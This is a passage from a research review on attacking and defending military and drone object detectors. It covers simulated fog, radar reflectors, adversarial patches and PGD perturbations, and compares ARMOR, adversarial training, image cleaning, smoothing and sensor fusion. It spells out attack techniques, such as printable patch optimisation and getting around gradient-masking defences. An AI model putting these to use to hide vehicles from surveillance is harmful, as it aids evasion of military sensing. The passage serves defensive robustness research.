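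On clear images, fog training lowered precision from 0.97 to 0.95, recall from 0.92 to 0.90, and mAP@50 from 0.956 to 0.938. The stricter mAP@50:95 in the table fell further, but an operator who wants to know whether a drone is present would hardly notice the difference.

These gains were measured on the same simulated fog, at the same ten densities, that the detector saw in training. The simulation makes fog thickest at the centre of the picture, whatever the drone's distance, and most of the drones are near the centre because operators kept the camera pointed at them. The researchers tested evenly spread fog only on the detector trained on clear images, so the results don't show whether the gain carries over to even a slightly different fog. In street scenes, scores on simulated fog predicted scores on real fog poorly, so the benefit in real fog could be much smaller.

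A defender could instead remove the fog from each image before detection. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compares the two approaches and concludes that training on foggy images is more reliable. Removing the fog helped most when the detector had not been trained on fog. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Kumar and Chadha found that fog removal can also add artefacts to clear images and cause false alarms.

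The detector's design also affects robustness. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) tested three detectors on DroneVehicle, a collection of vehicle images taken from drones. Adding random blur and noise to the training images made all three more robust. After this training, the plainest detector kept an average of 92% of its clean-image mAP under six kinds of simulated damage, while a detector that also estimates how reliable its inputs are kept 97%. The ​second detector's clean-image mAP was also 1.5 points higher.

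### A fixed reflector in radar images

RAND's radar experiment tested training against corner reflectors, which an opponent might put on a vehicle. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their detector on images with simulated reflectors, its mAP recovered from 0.32 to 0.56, close to the 0.57 it scored without reflectors. The scenes were MSTAR vehicle crops pasted into larger radar images, and the reflector was always at the centre of the vehicle.

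This is nearly a full recovery, but a known, fixed disturbance is the easiest kind to train against. The reflector had the same simulated shape and position in training and testing. The reflector also left enough of the vehicle's echo for the detector to use.

If only one change is available to the opponent, the worst case that adversarial training targets is also the average case, so corruption training is enough. The two cases differ once the opponent can choose the number, size, position and tilt of the reflectors.

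Zhang and colleagues looked for the most damaging positions for three reflectors. An efficient gradient-based search failed because pasting a reflector into an image gave the algorithm no usable gradient. They then tried every position on a few images and found that the reflectors did most harm when clustered near a single vehicle. They did not retrain the detector on images with such clusters or test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely. Retraining would not help in that case, because the image would contain no trace of the vehicle. They also do not report the retrained detector's score on vehicles without reflectors, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

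Zhang and colleagues argue that because retraining is easy, an opponent can use an attack only once if the defender discovers it. Their experiment supports this for exact repeats of an attack. But the defender needs examples to train on, and the RAND team acknowledges that attacks that hide vehicles are hard to notice.

### ARMOR and patches computed against the defence

ARMOR, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, tests random changes against an attacker who can recompute the adversarial pattern. The main experiment used 843 images of civilian cars from a fixed camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. Wang and colleagues chose such a small set because labelled images from a new site are usually scarce. The attacker designs one patch to work on the roof of any car. The defender starts with a YOLOv3 detector already trained to find cars in other overhead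 images, then trains it further on images of the street.

They made ten copies of each image and gave them random simulated weather, such as snow, rain, fog or a change of light. They also placed a square of random pixels in the middle of every car, with new pixels in each pass through the data. Training had three phases:

1. The detector trains on whole images.
2. It trains on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black.
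3. It trains on a mixture of whole and blackened images.

The black backgrounds stop the detector from relying on the surroundings, and the random patches train it to recognize cars with something on their roofs. The final phase is necessary because after the second phase the detector tends to treat anything that is not black as a car. The patches are not computed against the model, so this is a form of corruption training. The method needs only the boxes the defender has already drawn.

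Wang and colleagues measured the average confidence on the true cars and also average precision. They built the method up one part at a time:

| Training | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transfer attack | Confidence, defence-aware attack | Average precision, defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| With weather images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
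| With random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With black backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Full method | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Weather images, the most conventional form of corruption training here, barely raised confidence under the defence-aware attack. Random patches raised it to 0.25, still far below the usual threshold of 0.50. Against the transfer attack, they raised average confidence to just above 0.50. The largest gain came with the black backgrounds. Wang and colleagues did not test black backgrounds without random patches, so it is unclear whether the backgrounds would work alone.

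#### When confidence and average precision disagree

With weather images, the attack cut average confidence to 0.14 but left average precision at 0.95. Average precision depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence. If the cars score 0.14 and everything else scores less, the ranking is still almost perfect, but a confidence threshold of 0.50 would remove most of the cars. Lowering the threshold to about 0.10 might recover many of them.

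Training with weather images gave an average precision of 0.95, and the full method raised it only to 0.97. This weakens the case for ARMOR only slightly, because an operator does not know when an attack is under way, and a very low threshold would probably cause many more false alarms in scenes more varied than one side street.

The black backgrounds had the opposite effect. Before the final phase, the detector assigned a confidence of 0.59 to the cars under attack, but it also assigned high confidence to many things that were not cars, so average precision was only 0.30. Judged only by its confidence on true cars, this detector would have looked almost as good as the finished one.

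#### Comparison with other defences

Wang and colleagues compared ARMOR with randomised smoothing and with two defences that process the image before detection. PAD looks for patches and covers them, and SHIELD uses JPEG compression to remove fine detail. All three used the detector trained with weather images.

| Defence | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 |
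| Fine-tuning with weather images | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| SHIELD | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| PAD | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Under the defence-aware attack, ARMOR's confidence was 0.62 and the other defences scored 0.14 to 0.30. For smoothing, SHIELD and PAD, the patch was designed to fool the underlying detector but not to get past the extra processing. A patch designed to do both might have lowered their scores further, so the comparison probably does not overstate ARMOR's advantage. SHIELD worked well against random patches because compression removes their fine detail, but the attacker's patches were smooth and survived compression. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but it was unstable on so few images and they left out the results.

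ARMOR also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on 541 images from a drone moving over a crowded car park, with a confidence of 0.71 against 0.43 under the defence-aware attack. On street images with simulated weather, ARMOR scored 0.54 under the same attack and ordinary fine-tuning about 0.35. With YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector suited to drones, a patch computed on YOLOv3 left ARMOR's confidence unchanged at 0.68. This is a weak test because ordinary fine-tuning also stayed above the threshold, at 0.55.

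#### Printed patches

The team then printed the transfer patch and fixed it to the roofs of real cars in the same street. ARMOR's average confidence was 0.75, against 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.01 for the detector without further training. These scores are close to those for the digital transfer patch, except that the detector without further training did even worse, so printing the patch did little to weaken the attack at this short range.

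The detectors' confidence varied widely from car to car, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for ARMOR and 0.37 for ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned detector probably found some cars easily and missed others entirely. Wang and colleagues did not print a patch computed against ARMOR itself, so the physical result covers only an attacker who knows nothing about the defence.

#### Costs and limits

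On clean images from the street, ARMOR lowered confidence slightly, from 0.96 to 0.92, and average precision stayed at 1.00. Confidence dropped much more under motion blur. Because driving real cars fast in a small area would be dangerous, the team tested blur by filming three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, using detectors trained on the street images. Without a patch, confidence was 0.65 with ARMOR and 0.95 with ordinary fine-tuning. With the printed patch, it was 0.59 with ARMOR and 0.23 with ordinary fine-tuning.

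Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR relies more on the car's own appearance, which blurring changes. If so, training that helps against patches can make a detector worse at handling ordinary image damage. A military user could try adding blurred vehicles to the training set, but nobody has tested whether the detector would stay resistant to patches.

The defence also weakened when the attack improved. Wang and colleagues varied several settings of the defence-aware attack, such as the optimiser and the score it minimises. ARMOR's confidence ranged from 0.66 down to 0.48, which is just below the usual threshold. The lowest figure came from a small change, starting the patch from random pixels instead of the existing transfer patch. A more thorough search could probably push confidence lower.

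Even the 0.62 in the main test is an average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the cars would score below 0.50 and disappear from the output.

The explanation for ARMOR's success is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues argue that it makes the detector rely only on features that matter for recognising cars. As evidence, they estimate that the detector's internal representation varies in 1.64 dimensions, against 1.74 for the undefended one. But this difference is small compared with the standard deviations, which are above 0.5.

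### How much of the loss training recovers

These experiments can be compared by the share of lost performance that training restored. In the fog experiment at a density of 0.09, mAP fell by 0.479 without fog training, and training restored 0.320 of that, or 67%. The other shares are calculated the same way. Some are based on accuracy, some on mAP and some on confidence, so only large differences between them mean much.

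| Disturbance | Training | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radar reflector | The same reflector | 96% |
| Moderate simulated fog | The same simulated fog | 67% |
| Thickest simulated fog | The same simulated fog | 13% |
| Twelve corruptions other than noise | Gaussian noise | 14% |
| Tiny white-box perturbation | Gaussian noise | 18% |
| Defence-aware patch | Random patches | 13% |
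| Defence-aware patch | Full ARMOR method | 59%, or 41% under the strongest attack |

In the white-box test by Rusak and colleagues, noise training raised accuracy under attack from 18.1% to 28.1%, while an adversarially trained network reached 58.5%. The attack could change each pixel by only 0.001 of the brightness range, about a thirtieth of the bound in TNO's main tests. The gain fits the theory that training on noise moves the decision boundary a little further away. It is not evidence of protection at 8/255, where TNO's attack defeated a detector that had some noise training.

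Corruption training is therefore worth using against sensor faults and weather that the defender can simulate well, as long as the damage leaves enough of the target visible. It can also defeat a pattern that the opponent reuses unchanged, once the defender has examples of it. Random corruption alone recovered less than a fifth of the lost performance when the opponent recomputed the pattern. ARMOR did much better on a small set of civilian cars, but its black backgrounds appear to account for most of the gain. The strongest attack still lowered ARMOR's average confidence below the detection threshold.

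## Experiments with adversarial training and other defences

Training on randomly corrupted images recovers little performance once an opponent recomputes the attack, so researchers have also trained models on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. This is the best-tested defence against small changes to the whole frame, although the strongest classifier on the main public leaderboard still mislabels 38% of everyday photographs under attack. There is less evidence for detectors. Other defences clean the image, take a vote over altered copies of it or add a second sensor. Their best results mostly come from tests against attackers who did not know about the defence.

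### One round of adversarial training

With projected gradient descent (PGD), the search method that Mądry and colleagues used, a round of training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Give every pixel a small random change within the perturbation bound.
3. Run the model on the altered images and calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel.
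4. Move each pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss. If that takes it past the bound, cut it back.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, often about ten times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
7. Take the next batch and start a new search against the updated weights.

With a bound of 8 brightness steps, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108.

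Ten-step adversarial training takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training because it repeatedly searches for new perturbations. A perturbation computed against earlier weights may no longer fool the model, so the trainer cannot simply store and reuse it.

Adversarial training is harder for detectors than for classifiers. A classifier can only give a wrong label, but a detector can miss a vehicle, misname it, misplace its box or report one that isn't there. A detector's loss is the sum of separate terms for the class, the box and the objectness score, and a perturbation that raises one term may barely affect the others. Training against false labels may therefore do little against an attack that hides vehicles. Detectors also work on larger images, which add computation to every step of the search for a perturbation. An 800 by 800 frame has about 13 times as many pixels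 as the 224 by 224 photographs common in classifier tests.

*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) reports that earlier attempts to harden detectors gave "a false sense of security". It attributes most of the achievable robustness to the backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into features. Developers usually train the backbone first as a classifier. When that stage included adversarial training, fast adversarial fine-tuning of the whole detector gave much better results than earlier defences. An army with few labelled images could therefore start from a published robust classifier and avoid most of the expense.

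### The February 2026 benchmark for detectors

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared recent attacks under equal conditions and then trained detectors on them. The team works at CEA-List, a French research institute, and had support from the European Defence Fund. It used seven detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on photographs from another collection, VOC2007. All four attacks change the whole image digitally:

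- CAA and EBAD make the detector misname objects.
- OSFD distorts the features inside the network, so objects may vanish, change name or appear from nowhere.
- PhantomSponges adds one universal pattern that produces false boxes.

The benchmark has no attack designed purely to hide objects, because the team found no recent one with public code. An army would want that kind of attack to hide a tank, and TNO's attack was of that kind.

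The table shows how much of its clean mAP each detector lost.

| Detector | Clean mAP | OSFD computed on YOLOv3 | OSFD computed on Mask R-CNN | EBAD computed for YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.76 | 91% | 67% | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.79 | 91% | 90% | 73% |
| FCOS | 0.79 | 93% | 89% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.80 | 90% | 90% | 54% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.87 | 86% | 99% | 17% |
| YOLOX | 0.88 | 84% | 76% | 12% |
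| DINO | 0.90 | 27% | 40% | 5% |

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks carry over poorly from convolutional networks to modern transformers, but only the results for DINO support this. DETR is also a transformer, and the Mask R-CNN tested has a transformer backbone, Swin-T, yet OSFD computed on the convolutional YOLOv3 cut their mAP by 90% and 86%. DINO was the most accurate detector in the test and used Swin-L, a much larger backbone, so its size or training may explain its resistance. DINO also lost more mAP when the attack was computed on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone resembles its own. The benchmark includes no attack computed on DINO itself, but the perturbations in *Corrupting Attention* worked on it.

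A model that withstands one attack can soon fail against a newer one. YOLOX lost only 12% to the 2023 attack EBAD, but 84% to OSFD, which appeared a year later. OSFD changed pixels by at most 7 of 255 brightness steps, slightly less than TNO's bound. Even so, it altered the images more visibly than a version of EBAD with a bound of 10, according to LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. The perturbation bound is therefore a poor guide to what an operator would notice.

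#### Which training mixture worked best

The team then fine-tuned YOLOv3 on attacked photographs. The table gives its mAP afterwards, using the strongest versions of CAA and EBAD.

| Fine-tuned on | No attack | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Clean images | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| PhantomSponges | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
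| EBAD | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| OSFD | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Training on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD gave the best overall defence. It kept the protection of OSFD training and removed most of the OSFD-trained detector's weakness to EBAD, with almost no further loss of performance on clean images. Winter and colleagues think that combining attacks on object location and object class forces the detector to learn more robust features.

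Mixing in clean images, as corruption training usually does, reduced robustness far more than it improved accuracy on clean images. When only a quarter of the training photographs carried the CAA attack, clean mAP was about two points higher than when all of them did, but mAP under OSFD fell from 0.53 to 0.23. Training on PhantomSponges' single pattern restored most of the loss from that pattern but much less of the loss from OSFD, a result similar to RAND's success against a fixed radar reflector.

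These results probably overstate the protection. On the team's graphics card, OSFD took 44 seconds per image, EBAD took 17 and CAA took 84. VOC2007 has about 5,000 training photographs, so attacking them all once with OSFD would take about 61 hours, and recomputing the attack in each of the 50 training passes would take four months. The team instead computed the attacked images on the original detector and trained on that fixed set. It then tested the hardened detectors on the same attacks, apparently without recomputing them against the new weights.

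The detector trained on OSFD scored slightly higher under a weak CAA attack than on clean images, which would be very unlikely if the attack had been computed against that detector. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised mAP under a weak EBAD attack from 0.22 to 0.49. Winter and colleagues credit the closer match between training and test photographs, but changing a detector's weights can also make an existing attack less effective. An older attack, TOG, cut the score of one copy of YOLOv3 from 0.79 to 0.02, but that of a copy from different software only from 0.76 to 0.59. The benchmark does not show how well a hardened detector would perform if an opponent captured it and computed a new attack against it.

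### Robust classifiers on the public leaderboard

The evidence for classifiers is better because RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them all with AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks that the software runs afresh against each model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected its figures in July 2026. The most robust model for each set of photographs scored as follows:

| Photographs | Perturbation bound | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack |
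|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model on the list dated from 2024, so better ones may exist. The pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the same size, but robustness fell by 30 points when the model had to separate 100 classes instead of 10. Robustness could also fall when a model has to tell similar armoured vehicles apart.

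Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design. Where that figure was available, adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. The best ordinary ImageNet model, at 91%, was 12 points more accurate than the most robust one, but part of that gap comes from its better design.

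All three leaders add a step called *MeanSparse* (2024) to a network that has already had adversarial training. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average. A step like this can make a standard attack fail without making the model more robust, so the paper also tests an attacker who knows about it. In that test, a small network's accuracy under attack was 51.6% without the step and 53.6% or 55.3% with it, depending on the setting. The gain is small, so most of the leaders' robustness must come from the adversarial training.

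### Why image cleaning passed its first tests

Cleaning each image before the model receives it, by JPEG compression or by removing patches, takes less computation than adversarial training. The patch-removal program Jedi looks for areas with unusually irregular pixels, while PAD looks for areas whose content and texture differ from their surroundings. Both leave the detector unchanged.

Some attacks are so fragile that almost any method of cleaning the image appears to stop them. In tests by Winter and colleagues, AFOG, a recent attack on transformer detectors, cut DETR's mAP to 0.13. Resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions brought mAP back up to 0.67, against 0.80 without an attack. A developer who tested only against AFOG would conclude that resizing is a good defence, but an attacker who expected the resizing could account for it when computing the attack.

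Cleaning can also disable the attacker's search while leaving the model's errors in place. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 brightness steps. Pixels at 116 and 117 both become 112, so the slope is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the defence appears to work. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the slope and apply it only when checking the result. Raising the pixel by 8, from 116 to 124, then raises the rounded value by 16, from 112 to 128, so the defence doubles the change.

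Researchers call this effect obfuscated gradients. Randomised defences also produce it, because the slope differs each time the model runs, but an attacker can get around this by averaging the slope over many runs.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* describes the development of attacks and defences as an arms race. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, stopped the attacks of its day, and Carlini and Wagner followed with a stronger attack in 2017. Defences that randomised or denoised the image came next. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences whose designers had reported white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. Designers then began to publish their own tests using attacks that took the defence into account, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke many of those defences too,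 with attacks tailored more carefully to each one.

*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) estimates how common successful perturbations are around an image, whereas most tests only check whether one exists. Most of the broken defences had not reduced the number of successful perturbations at all. Ordinary data augmentation, which is related to training on corrupted images, did reduce it, but not enough to raise accuracy under attack.

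Zheng and colleagues tested patch defences on 94,000 images containing 94 types of patch. Defences with complex or random components, and those that look for properties common to all patches, held up better than the rest against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. A defence's success at locating patches was a poor measure of its value, presumably because masking a patch can also mask the vehicle under it. The detector's average precision on the attacked object was a better measure.

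Standard attacks can still give reliable results for some kinds of model, so the RobustBench leaderboard restricts the designs it accepts. It excludes models whose gradients are zero, for example, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. There is no such leaderboard for cleaning defences on military detectors, so a buyer would need to commission a test in which the attacker knows about the defence.

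### Defences for radar images

Researchers had tried adversarial training on synthetic aperture radar by 2020. *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024) describes work in which researchers perturbed MSTAR images directly, but for CVDome perturbed the recorded echoes and then formed images from them. Adversarial training later protected radar classifiers less well against SRAW-Attack, which warps the image, than against ordinary pixel changes.

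Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, adapted randomised smoothing to radar. They kept the vote over many altered copies but replaced the noise with a change of viewpoint:

1. A generative model receives the radar image, which may carry an attack, and the angles from which the radar recorded it.
2. The model draws the same vehicle as a radar would record it from a randomly chosen angle.
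3. It repeats this several times, for example ten.
4. An ordinary classifier labels each new image, and the most common label wins.

The generator has learned what radar images of vehicles normally look like, so it tends not to reproduce the perturbation. The test used MSTAR's ten vehicle types. The table gives the share of correct labels. Randomised smoothing used 100 noisy copies, and semantic smoothing used ten new views.

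| Attack | No defence | Randomised smoothing, noise 0.002 | Randomised smoothing, noise 0.02 | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% | 20% | 95% |
| PGD, bound 0.001 | 44% | 60% | 20% | 95% |
| PGD, bound 0.005 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 94% |
| One added radar reflection | 59% | 63% | 17% | 91% |
| Three added radar reflections | 31% | 28% | 16% | 86% |

With a single new view, semantic smoothing labelled only 85% of unattacked images correctly, less than the undefended classifier, so its higher clean accuracy comes from voting over several views. The added reflections imitate bright points that small objects on the vehicle could cause. They did more damage than the pixel changes, perhaps because the generator treated some of them as parts of the vehicle.

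The attacks in this test did not take the generator into account, and Brignac and colleagues leave defence-aware attacks to future work. Like semantic smoothing, many other cleaning defences seemed effective before someone designed attacks against them. An attacker with a copy of the generator could look for changes that survive the redrawing. The generator was also trained only on MSTAR's vehicles, so it might redraw an unfamiliar vehicle as a familiar one.

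Randomised smoothing looks worse here than it should, apparently because the radar classifier had not been trained on noise. Its accuracy fell to 29% at a noise level of 0.01, whereas the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained on noise coped with much higher levels. At the lowest noise level, smoothing gave the best clean accuracy in the whole test but could certify almost nothing.

The paper reports 500 test images, but most of its percentages fit a total of 550. The undefended classifier's scores under attack fit 495, which is 90% of 550, probably because they exclude images it misclassified before the attack. Correcting for this would lower those scores by up to six points, far too little to change the ranking.

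### Adding a second sensor

A printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a radar. Zhang and colleagues at RAND therefore argue that an opponent who cannot reach the data stream would struggle to fool a camera, a radar and a radio-listening system at once, though they did not test a combined system. TNO's results give the argument some support, since patterns lost most of their effect when moved between visible light and infrared.

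How much extra sensors help depends heavily on how the system combines their detections. Suppose an attack hides a tank from the camera 90% of the time, while an infrared camera and a radar each miss it 20% of the time for reasons unrelated to the attack. If the misses are independent and any one sensor can raise an alert, the system overlooks the tank 3.6% of the time. If two sensors must agree, it overlooks the tank 33% of the time. Letting any one sensor raise an alert produces more false alarms, however. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm on 5% of scenes, the system would give one on 14%.

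Misses by different sensors are often not independent. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with no attacker involved. The car carried a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, so a majority vote would also have failed. The software also reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier track each time. The RAND team recommends that a military system keep a running record of objects and match new detections to it regardless of their labels.

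In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) trained a separate classifier on each channel of visible and infrared aerial images of vehicles, then tested attacks computed on one channel against the classifiers for the others. The infrared classifier resisted the two weakest attacks, both single-step, but the team did not find a defence against the four stronger ones. The paper proposes combining the channels but reports results only for separate models. The infrared channel records reflected sunlight at wavelengths just beyond red, so the results do not show how thermal cameras would perform.

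An attacker who has the combined model can alter both images together, as the digital attack CamoShift did with pairs of visible and infrared images. A second sensor therefore adds little protection against an attacker who controls both image streams.

To fool a system that fuses several sensors, an opponent without access to the network has to change an object's colour, heat and radar echo at once. Computed patterns don't yet seem to do this, but armies already use camouflage nets that reduce all three signatures. A tank can also avoid detection by a radio-listening system by keeping its radio off. Fusion therefore protects better against a printed pattern made for one camera than against ordinary concealment.

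### Choosing a defence for a small drone

A small drone has little power to spare, so the amount of computation a defence needs matters more during flight than during training. The studies measured different things, so the table can compare them only roughly.

| Defence | Effect on clean performance | Evidence of robustness | Data needed | Extra work per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | About 9 points lost on ImageNet | 62% correct at 4/255 | A large labelled set or a robust backbone | None |
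| ARMOR | Confidence falls from 0.96 to 0.92 | Confidence of 0.62 under a defence-aware patch | 780 labelled images | None |
| Compression or patch removal | Usually small loss | Weak against defence-aware attacks | None, or examples of patches | One cleaning step |
| Randomised smoothing | Large loss at useful noise levels | A guarantee, for tiny changes only | Noisy copies of the training set | 100 model runs or more |
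| Semantic smoothing | Gain of 5 points on MSTAR | 86 to 95%, no defence-aware test | Radar views from many angles | Ten generated images and ten model runs |
| Sensor fusion | Depends on the sensors | No physical attack on all sensors tested | Matching images from each sensor | One model run per sensor |

None of these studies gives run times on a drone's processor, but the number of model runs allows a rough estimate. If a processor can run its detector 60 times a second, smoothing with 100 noisy copies takes about 1.7 seconds per frame. In that time, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures another 50. Semantic smoothing needs fewer copies, but its generator refines each image in many steps. A second sensor also adds weight.

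Adversarial training and ARMOR change only the model's weights, so they add no computation in flight. A robust model may need to be larger, but the increase looks modest. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists three ImageNet classifiers with 23 to 29 million weights that stayed 43 to 50% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255. A model with 104 million weights also reached 50%, so the training method can matter as much as size. At one byte per weight, the smallest model would occupy 23 megabytes.

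Neither method defends against every threat, because the leaderboard models were trained against faint changes to the whole image and Wang and colleagues designed ARMOR against patches on vehicles. A patch is the more plausible threat to most drones because the attacker does not need access to the video stream. Training like ARMOR's is therefore the better first choice, with images of blurred vehicles added to offset its weakness under motion blur. The slower defences suit a computer on the ground, which could apply them to a few doubtful images while the radio link holds.

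## Outdoor trials with printed patterns and military red-team tests

Printed patterns have had mixed success outdoors. In one trial, patches on car roofs cut a detector's scores by up to 80% when seen from 40 metres up. In RAND's trial with a Jeep, the patterns stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet (30 metres). Both teams gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and used civilian vehicles. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a programme to test attacks under more realistic conditions.

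### What a printed pattern must survive

A digital attacker sets pixel values directly, but the printer, outdoor light, the air and the camera can all change a printed pattern before it reaches the detector.

Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and found that average chroma, a measure of how vivid a colour is, fell by 46%. They then computed two patches with the same settings, except that one could use all screen colours and the other only colours the printer could reproduce. In simulated aerial images, the printable patch was stronger against three of six models that label every pixel and weaker against two of four detectors. The other five models showed no clear difference. An attacker who measures the printer's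 colours in advance may therefore lose little of the patch's effectiveness by using only printable colours.

Loss of detail is harder to avoid. If each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a patch 2 metres wide spans about 36 pixels. A design 256 cells wide then has about seven cells across each pixel, and the camera averages them. In the simulated images, raising the camera from 20 to 60 metres reduced the typical vehicle from 5,455 pixels to 694. A slanted view shrinks the pattern further, since a roof seen from 70 degrees off the vertical looks about a third as long as from directly above. The patch also has to fit on a flat part of the vehicle, and sun and shade change its brightness.

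Researchers allow for all this by computing the patch over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write it as

min over p of E [ L( f(t(x, p)), y′ ) ]

where p is the patch, x a scene, t a random change of size, position or rotation, f the detector and y′ the output the attacker wants. L is the loss and E the average over scenes and changes. Other teams also vary brightness and contrast, and add penalties for unprintable colours and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The method resembles corruption training, except that the random changes prepare the attacker's pattern instead of the defender's model. It also has the same weakness, because the simulated changes may not match the real ones.

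### RAND's Jeep trial

Zhang and colleagues at RAND drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote site with dense foliage and open desert. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). The team fixed one or more patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They computed the patches against three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on a different image collection, and assumed that the attacker had an exact copy of each.

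When the team added the patches digitally to images from the detectors' training datasets, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches had much less effect. In sample frames from 100 feet, the detectors still picked up the Jeep but boxed it as two separate objects. An analyst who checked either box would have looked in the right place. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly, and the patches stopped interfering with detection.

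RAND gives no detection rates for the printed patches, so the size of the effect below 100 feet is unknown. The detectors were also poorly suited to the site. Two were trained on overhead images of towns and suburbs, none had a "Jeep" class, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The digital and outdoor tests used different scenes, so printing may not explain the whole difference in their results. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), by Hartnett and colleagues, also found such attacks harder to carry out than earlier work suggested. Hartnett also co-wrote the RAND report, and the paper probably describes the same trial.

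Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue that an opponent would need patches at least the size of football fields to fool aircraft at realistic distances, which would limit patches to targets that seldom move. This assumes that the camera's view widens with distance, as it does with a fixed lens. A surveillance aircraft can carry a longer lens, which puts more pixels on both the vehicle and the patch. If a car 4.5 metres long spans 40 pixels, a roof patch 1.2 metres long spans about 11, whatever the aircraft's height. Fooling a detector with a patch 11 pixels long is hard, but the attacker does not necessarily need a bigger one. RAND's stronger point is that the attacker cannot choose how large the vehicle appears in the image.

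Because a patch is unlikely to work at every scale, Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each frame and running detectors suited to different scales. Disagreement between the detectors could prompt a human review. The team did not test this defence, which would multiply the computation for each frame.

### Patches that worked outdoors

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had more success against cameras at greater heights. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector, whose workings they knew fully, on a street filmed from a building at a height of 40 metres and in a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres. One design was a paper patch on the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The other was three long strips on the ground around the car, which an attacker could lay out before driving the car into place.

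The table shows how far the patches reduced the average objectness score.

| Setting | Patch | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, parked in sun | Roof | 75% | 72% | not tested |
| Street, parked in shade | Roof | 75% | 80% | not tested |
| Street, moving | Roof | 66% | 71% | not tested |
| Street, parked in sun | Ground strips | 57% | 25% | not tested |
| Car park, parked in sun | Roof | 49% | 25% | not tested |
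| Car park, parked in shade | Roof | not tested | not tested | 79% |

If a car's detection score starts at 0.90, an 80% drop lowers it to 0.18, far below the usual threshold of 0.50, while a 25% drop lowers it only to 0.68, so the detector would still report the car.

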